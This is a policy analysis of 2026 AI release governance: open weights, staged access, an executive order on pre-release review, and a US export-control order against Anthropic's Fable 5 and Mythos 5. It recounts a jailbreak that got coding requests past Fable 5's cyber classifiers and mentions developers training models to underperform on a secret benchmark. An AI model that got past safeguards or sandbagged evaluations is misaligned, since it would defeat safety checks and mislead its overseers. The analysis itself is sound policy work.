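Open-weight models also have to be tested differently. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to do malicious tasks, to see what an attacker could make of it. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that people have since made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. It accepts that OpenAI's approach seemed sensible, but objects that the company set its own standard and that nobody outside supervised the decision.

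DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models did most to make open weights popular, used to publish its models' weights routinely. It said it released all of them publicly, under a licence that let anyone use and change them. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company had apparently not tested version 3.2 for safety before releasing it in late 2025.

On 3 December 2026 the company published conditions for withholding future weights, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported the next day. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will rate each model separately in each area, and Inc. Russia described three levels:

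| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Its standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open models, but below the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by its ethics committee; it may release the model in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

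If DeepSeek cannot show a margin for an L3 model, it can delay the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It will decide separately whether to offer the model on its website and through its API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also plans to switch off the service's protections when it tests models meant for download.

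This is a sensible way to take marginal uplift into account. But the levels depend on what rivals have released, so a model can move from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer, simply because a competitor launches something better. Every L2 release also raises the baseline for open models, so the next one can be a little more dangerous and still count as L2.

Outsiders also can't easily check the policy. DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally, and its limits rest mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. The site also cited an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek has not said it will withhold any particular model. Even if it does, the open-weight lag depends on when the first capable developer publishes, and that developer could be Moonshot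 or Z.ai.

### The case for open weights

DeepSeek still wants to publish most of its weights. It argues that open weights make models more transparent, give users more control over their data and speed up research, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. It could also have kept using its model in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone.

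Open weights make models cheaper too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer these models, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The paper raises the concern that Chinese models have become the default because American companies publish weights only occasionally. AI companies have asked Congress to let them cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. The institute would allow such cooperation only for companies that agreed to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk checks.

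The best security argument for open weights is that they help the defenders whom staged access leaves out. The maintainer of a small program can use an open model to search it for flaws without applying for access. Researchers can also study the model itself, including how easily someone can remove its refusals.

The strongest open models are harder to run than to download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an office computer's memory. Most maintainers and many small-time criminals would have to rent access from a hosting company. That company could watch for misuse, but a criminal with enough money could rent bare servers instead and run the model unobserved.

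Whether publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. A company with a half-life of 30 days could probably use a new open model to fix most of its flaws before many attackers exploited them. An open-source project with a half-life of 230 days would mostly get a longer list of flaws it has no time to fix, while attackers could use the same model to find flaws themselves. This favours publishing the weights some months after a hosted launch, once maintainers have had the time and money to catch up.

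Banning open models would be less useful. The Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese ones, which American technology companies oppose, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. A ban could stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, but a gang abroad would ignore it.

The Chinese government could do more, since it can stop its own companies from publishing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that observers had predicted such a crackdown since January 2025, yet companies had kept releasing models. Xi Jinping had called for more open source a month earlier. The export restrictions China proposed in October make a crackdown more plausible, but it would be rash to plan a head start on the assumption that one will happen.

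### Advantages for the chosen partners

Early access is also worth money. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, took part in both Glasswing and Daybreak. A small competitor without access cannot offer its customers the same searches, however good its staff are. Anthropic's preference for organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people adds to this disadvantage because it favours large companies.

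The usual reply is that the public benefits when these companies fix their products. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a rival's customers who use Windows are safer too. Patching a program with a billion users protects more people than patching one with a thousand, so a fair lottery for early access would be a poor way to improve security. The argument is convincing for companies that maintain widely used software, but less so for companies that are paid to search other people's code for flaws, because those companies profit when their rivals lack access.

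Both developers have reduced the problem by admitting more organisations and letting others apply. OpenAI's sales through security firms help small customers, though they give those firms something valuable to sell. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to helping frontline defenders, which should matter more to organisations that could not have paid for access.

Whoever chooses the partners also gains political power. At first the companies chose alone. In July Reporter.gr relayed a CNBC report that partners might need the US government's approval in future, although a White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases. An organisation that criticises the company or the administration might reasonably worry about its place on the list, as might a foreign government whose power stations depend on access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually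 be best suited to run this kind of work. That would separate the choice of partners from the company's sales, but the partners would still have an advantage over everyone else.

The simplest way to limit that advantage is to keep the early access period short. In the example with a 30-day half-life, defenders fix 500 flaws in the first month and only about 63 in the fourth, while a security firm with exclusive access can keep winning customers every month.

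## Government review before release

In a review before release, officials learn about a model or use it before the public does. The company cares most about whether it can still launch if officials object.

| Form of review | What the company does | Can it launch if officials object? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells officials about the model | Yes | The Biden administration's reporting rule of 2023 |
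| Testing | Lets officials run the model | Yes | CAISI's voluntary agreements |
| Advice | Hears officials' concerns before it decides | Yes | An intelligence agency's warning about a planned attack |
| Permission | Waits for approval | No | The FDA's approval of a new drug |

In practice, an advisory review can become a requirement to get permission. A company will probably agree to officials' request to wait two weeks if it expects an export order for refusing.

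### The text of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 provides for testing and gives officials a say in who gets a model early. Under the order, security agencies develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding that a model is covered. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. The government's 30 days with a covered model come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

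The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to the date partners get access, but news reports often describe them as running up to the public launch, as The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* did. The difference matters when a company uses staged access. Suppose partners get a model 90 days before the public does. Under the order's wording, the government could have it 120 days before the public. If the 30 days ran up to the public launch, the government would get the model 60 days after the partners did.

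In May, Trump declined to sign an earlier draft of the executive order that would have let companies give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its "wider release", Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported. AI companies had reportedly pressed for 14 days. If government security teams fix half of their remaining known flaws every 30 days, they would fix about 276 of 1,000 flaws in 14 days, 500 in 30 days and 875 in 90 days.

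The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods may end at different points. If "wider release" meant the public launch, a company with a 90-day partner stage could give the government 120 days before the launch under the signed order, compared with 90 under the draft. A company that launched straight to the public would give it only 30 days under the signed order.

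Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies could still need permission under other powers, because the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into a "voluntary" review could not sue on the basis of the order itself.

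### GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software, check that the flaws are real and decide which repairs come first. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It did not name any participating company, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit group Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over access to government records.

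A clearinghouse could speed up patching, the slowest part of staged access. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's partners search the same open-source program for flaws, its volunteer maintainers may get two reports of one flaw and several false alarms. If the clearinghouse merged and checked the reports first, the maintainers could spend more time writing patches.

The clearinghouse would also hold a list of serious unpatched flaws, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The NSA's involvement creates a conflict of interest, because an unpatched flaw can help the agency get into a foreign network. The order makes repair part of the clearinghouse's job but sets no deadline for telling a maintainer about a flaw.

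Companies also want legal protection when they share this kind of information. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on liability protections in a 2015 law. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to lapse again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

### The unpublished framework

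Officials finished the detailed framework for reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But the government has not disclosed who takes part, and a company that agreed in August could still decline to submit its next model.

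What outsiders know about the text comes mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these terms on the day of the briefing:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The text does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
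- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review.

The definition may be vague because the precise threshold belongs in the classified benchmark, but a company can't plan around a threshold it hasn't seen. In September, one source complained in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Officials had not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

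Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a model at this stage gives a better picture of what customers will get, since a model can improve between versions, as Claude Mythos Preview did. However, testing this late leaves the company less time to fix what the reviewers find.

Another reported term would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the company's staff, which would be a real burden because developers use unreleased models in their work. It could also mean the people who handle the government's copy, which would fit the order's mention of insider risk.

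The framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse, so an American developer could avoid review by publishing its weights. But a voluntary framework could do little about the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, since they have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Some American developers of open models would rather be included, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The day after the briefing, the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

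Officials have given several reasons for not publishing the text. One said in August that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Others cited national security and ongoing changes to the document. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The letter is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group (ARI (2026)).

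On 30 October, eight days after Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records totalled 60 pages and included a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and relied partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the remark was wrong or somebody classified the text later.

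### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review before this framework existed. The main events took less than a month:

- **12 June:** The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export control order, and Anthropic suspended its two newest models worldwide.
- **26 June:** At the administration's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved customers only.
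- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.
- **9 July:** OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public.

OpenAI complied under protest, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described the approvals as "customer by customer". The limited preview lasted 13 days, which is not comparable to the order's 30-day period because that period comes before any partner gets the model.

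The administration has repeatedly denied that it controls launches. When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was not conducting AI model oversight, as Daily, Halse and colleagues noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. In July an official denied that the government approved or rejected releases.

The withheld records suggest how that denial could be literally true. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of them are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it drew these partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Companies apparently proposed customers, and officials cleared some or all of them. Officials could do this without approving a launch.

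The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview. The government's list of the records does not include model names, so that message may have been about Anthropic's Mythos 5, which officials were also restoring to selected users around that time.

### Whether the review was voluntary

No known law required OpenAI to limit its release. But when OpenAI agreed to do so, its main rival was still under export controls that the government had imposed with 90 minutes' notice. A source told Axios in August that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

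A company may have good reason to comply even if nobody threatens it. Suppose a two-week limited release costs it $50 million in sales, while an order like the one Anthropic received would cost it $500 million. If refusing creates a 10% chance of such an order, the expected cost of refusing is also $50 million. At 20%, it is $100 million, which is $50 million more than the cost of complying, so the company complies unless it values its independence at more than that difference.

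Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had a real choice. It criticised the process publicly and still launched less than two weeks later. It had also voluntarily limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, so it may have been willing to start GPT-5.6 with a small group, though it would presumably have preferred to choose the group itself.

The framework is legally voluntary, but "voluntary" describes the GPT-5.6 preview poorly because businesses needed officials' approval to use the model. The public launch is harder to classify because officials may have agreed to the date or only been told about it.

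Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reported. That description fits the preview better than it fits the framework, which a company can apparently decline to join. A formal licence would also normally protect companies through published criteria and a decision they could challenge in court, neither of which OpenAI had.

### Reviews after July

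Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Messages clearing trusted partners also continued after GPT-5.6. There were 28 in 84 days, the last dated 17 September. Officials therefore cleared early users throughout the summer, before and after they finished the framework.

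That period includes the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September. The US government seems very likely to have reviewed Astra, because UK AISI tested the model before its release and a senior official later said that the policy was for American testing to come first. It is much less clear whether American officials influenced Astra's launch date, safeguards or first customers. The withheld messages might contain the answer to the last of these questions, but only if some of them concern Astra.

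### Who does the testing

The order gives the NSA the central role and does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The agencies designing the process only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST, which houses CAISI. Yet CAISI already tests frontier models under its own agreements with developers. The NSA has secret information about threats, so the reviews would presumably be better if it worked with CAISI.

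CAISI has a budget of about $10 million, which is small for a centre that tests several companies' models, and it has reportedly stopped publishing. Its staff now reportedly answer informally to the White House, which matters much more than the centre's new name, CAISSI.

Working closely with the White House could help testers get a quick decision when they find something alarming. But it also makes it easier for political staff to suppress an awkward result or use one against a company they dislike. Anthropic, which has been in open conflict with the administration, would have reason to distrust a test result that no outsider could check.

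In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, whose reported work does not include testing models. It coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) described a first meeting in late October about how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the Force's vice chairs.

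The Force's clearest link to testing is the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January. The companies will choose and pay these auditors, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The audits could catch careless mistakes, but they are a weak check on a company that wants to launch a model despite a known risk.

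### Which parts should be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. The tasks might also reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Keeping the partners secret also helps, because spies could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to decide whose accounts to steal.

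But errors in secret tests can go unnoticed. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 60% of a benchmark's 50 tasks. A model completes 31, or 62%, but a setup error let it skip the hard part of five of them. With those five counted as failures, it would have scored 52%. UK AISI made a similar mistake with its Zero Energy range, and outsiders know to discount the result because the institute disclosed the error. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to.

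Secrecy about the process is harder to defend. Neil Chilson, who opposes requiring official approval of models, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works". Publishing how a company submits a model, who reviews it and how long they have would not help a model with the test, and it would let small developers decide whether to take part. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the review tests for incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap.

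The NSA now both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to provide outside checks without publishing the benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

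A second group of experts would probably have caught the setup error in the example. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the centres depend on the Defense Department for contracts. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers both manageable. The step would be easier to accommodate if the assessors checked the benchmark in advance, rather than using up part of every developer's 30 days.

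The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For example, NIST could require an applicant to maintain software that hospitals or power companies depend on, and to have a team that can fix flaws quickly. A small company that met the criteria could then challenge a refusal, even if the list of partners stayed secret.

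## Export control applied to a model people were already using

Unlike the voluntary review, an export control order is binding. In June 2026, three days after the public began using Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an order against that model and Claude Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

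### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of 11 June and shared a report on how it had got past the model's safeguards.

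Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

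This kind of notice, called an is-informed letter, tells one company that it now needs an export licence, and it takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that Commerce had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter covered everyone except American citizens and permanent residents, so it applied to some of the company's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone.

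On 26 June, after two weeks of meetings, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

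### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way through the guardrails between Fable 5 and Mythos's cyber abilities, and that this jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

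Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

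By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it acknowledged that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave users almost no capability that other models didn't already offer.

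The safeguards had still let through something Anthropic wanted them to block. The company said its classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a margin around the dangerous ones, and that Amazon's technique had only got requests in this margin past them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags ordinary coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

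Neither side has proved its main claim in public. Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon implied that the jailbreak unlocked something only Mythos could do, but the government has not shown this. Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could match the results in the report, but the tests do not show how much more a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic also did not respond in either statement to the claim that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

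A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and already had its cyber classifiers off. Another reported motive would explain that better. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

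### The legal authorities

Lutnick cited two authorities. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

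Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that § 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked for the facts behind the supposed military intelligence risk. Lutnick had told Anthropic that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China or Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he had not explained how.

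According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that "is-informed" letters do not necessarily go through BIS's licensing process. His explanation may be a good answer for § 744.22, but it does not obviously answer the House members' question about § 4817.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Lutnick had used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict every foreigner. The government could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can sign up through a company in Germany. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers' identities, but a poor one for locking out a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic already employs.

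### Technology, release and deemed exports

Even with valid authority, Commerce can apply export controls only if there is a controlled item and an export of it. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick never identified the other item. If he meant that the models themselves were technology, it was the first time Commerce had said so of a model rather than its weights or source code. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone used the word for systems like Claude.

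The most familiar kind of export is sending something out of the country, but the regulations also cover a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives a Chinese colleague the plans for a controlled engine has exported them to China, even if the plans never leave the building.

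A release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one.

The regulations also exclude published material. The Harvard essay presented this as a plausible defence for Anthropic, since the exclusion covers widely disseminated software. But the defence looks weak because Anthropic had only sold access to Fable 5 and had never published its weights or code. It would be much stronger for an American developer that posts its weights online, even though nobody can reverse that kind of release.

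### One prompt from a foreign student

Suppose an Indian citizen studying in Chicago on a student visa sends Fable 5 one prompt. Anthropic might be exporting any of three things to India: the weights, a dangerous answer, or access to the running model.

Rozenshtein considered the model's weights the best fit for export control. But a foreign student who uses the model never receives the weights, so Anthropic has not exported them to her. The result would probably be different if she worked at Anthropic and could open the file. A control on the weights would therefore affect foreign staff but not ordinary users.

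If the student asks about Jane Austen, the answer is not technology that the regulations cover. If she asks for a program that breaks into a hospital's network and gets one, the answer might count as technology. Rozenshtein suggested that some outputs could be information necessary to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. Anthropic would clearly have "released" that answer to her. An answer that only repeats a public security notice would presumably fall under the exclusion for published material.

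However, this theory does not match the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models without listing any forbidden outputs. When the student logs in, the model has not yet produced an answer, so a rule that keeps her from logging in restricts only potential access to information.

**Access to the running model.** Access is the only one of the three that the student gets whatever she asks, and the order treated it as an export. The legal case for doing so is also the weakest of the three. She sees text on a screen, but not the weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website. If the student used Fable 5 from Delhi during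 the holidays, the weights would stay in the United States and only the answer would cross the border.

To justify blocking a user's question about Jane Austen, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The legal case for a complete ban therefore depended partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

### Distillation and object code

The government has a better argument for treating access as an export. If distillation works well enough, giving a rival access to a model might amount to slowly handing over the technology. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of trying distillation.

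Suppose a rival needs 5 million answers to copy one of Fable's skills, and Anthropic limits each account to 1,000 prompts a day. The student would need almost 14 years to collect them on her own, so her one prompt makes hardly any difference. A company with 5,000 fake accounts could collect them in a day. A rule against bulk querying and fake accounts would deal with the problem more directly than a rule about nationality, and it would also catch an American front company.

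The Harvard essay replies by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can reverse engineer object code into source code, although this is slow and difficult. Yet the deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release merely because the model could be distilled.

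This is a good argument about the current rules, but it is less persuasive as policy because it depends on distillation also being slow and inefficient. If copying a frontier model became easy, BIS would have a good reason to write a new rule for hosted models.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to technology already subject to export rules. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took the bill as evidence that BIS did not yet have this power. That evidence is only moderate, because one chamber's vote does not change the law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. But together with the three BIS opinions, it makes the government's reading hard to defend.

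### Free speech and the lawsuit that ended early

An order that stops people from getting answers is also open to a free-speech challenge. The challenger would probably need to invoke the First Amendment itself, because Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no exemption for "informational materials." The Berman Amendment provides one, and Fable's answers might well qualify, but it limits only controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions.

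The government would presumably reply that it was controlling what a tool could do, as it argued about encryption software in the 1990s. That argument is fairly strong for a program that breaks into hospital computers, but weak for an essay on Jane Austen, which the order also blocked.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also made the argument about informational materials.

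Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a ruling on whether using a model is an export, so BIS can make the same claim again. If it does and lifts the order within three weeks, as it did before, the next lawsuit may also end without a ruling.

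### How well the instrument worked

The order's main advantage was speed. Commerce acted within about a day of Amazon's call, while an ordinary rule would have taken months. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers new ways to attack hospitals, a day's delay could have caused serious harm.

But Anthropic could not build a system for checking nationality in 90 minutes, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. As written, the order was too narrow for the danger Sacks described. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American ransomware gang could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost access.

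Outsiders learned the terms mainly because journalists obtained the letters. There are sometimes good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description of a jailbreak would help people repeat it. Those reasons do not apply to the test that Commerce used, and it has never published one. Hoefer described two possible tests:

- Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do.
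- Under a capability test, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability.

Anthropic's defence relied on the incremental-risk test, which is close to marginal uplift. Hoefer thought critics underrated the capability test. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. Officials would also find a capability test easier to apply, because they would not have to know what every other model can do.

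If Anthropic's results are right, Commerce did not consistently apply either an incremental-risk test or a capability test. The first would have left Fable 5 online, and the second would have taken GPT-5.5 offline too.

Lutnick also kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) complained that he had set no criteria for doing so and had not promised notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm's lawyers had an interest in the matter, but the complaint is fair. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so that other developers would at least know whether the controls applied to them. Kessler seemed reluctant to do that. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security",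 and that companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409.

Much of the harm fell on foreign defenders. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, but the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. In a July blog post, Moussouris argued that the cutoff had inconvenienced but not slowed Chinese developers who distil American models, though eighteen days is too short a period to tell whether it slowed them.

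The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the models for two weeks, while the government wanted the company to repair Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed for such repairs and, over time, make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Customers with foreign employees faced a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find out which of their internal tools sent requests to the models and which foreign employees used those tools. A bank's legal department, for example, might not know that a coding program used Fable 5.

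### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

The suspicion that the order was a punishment grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

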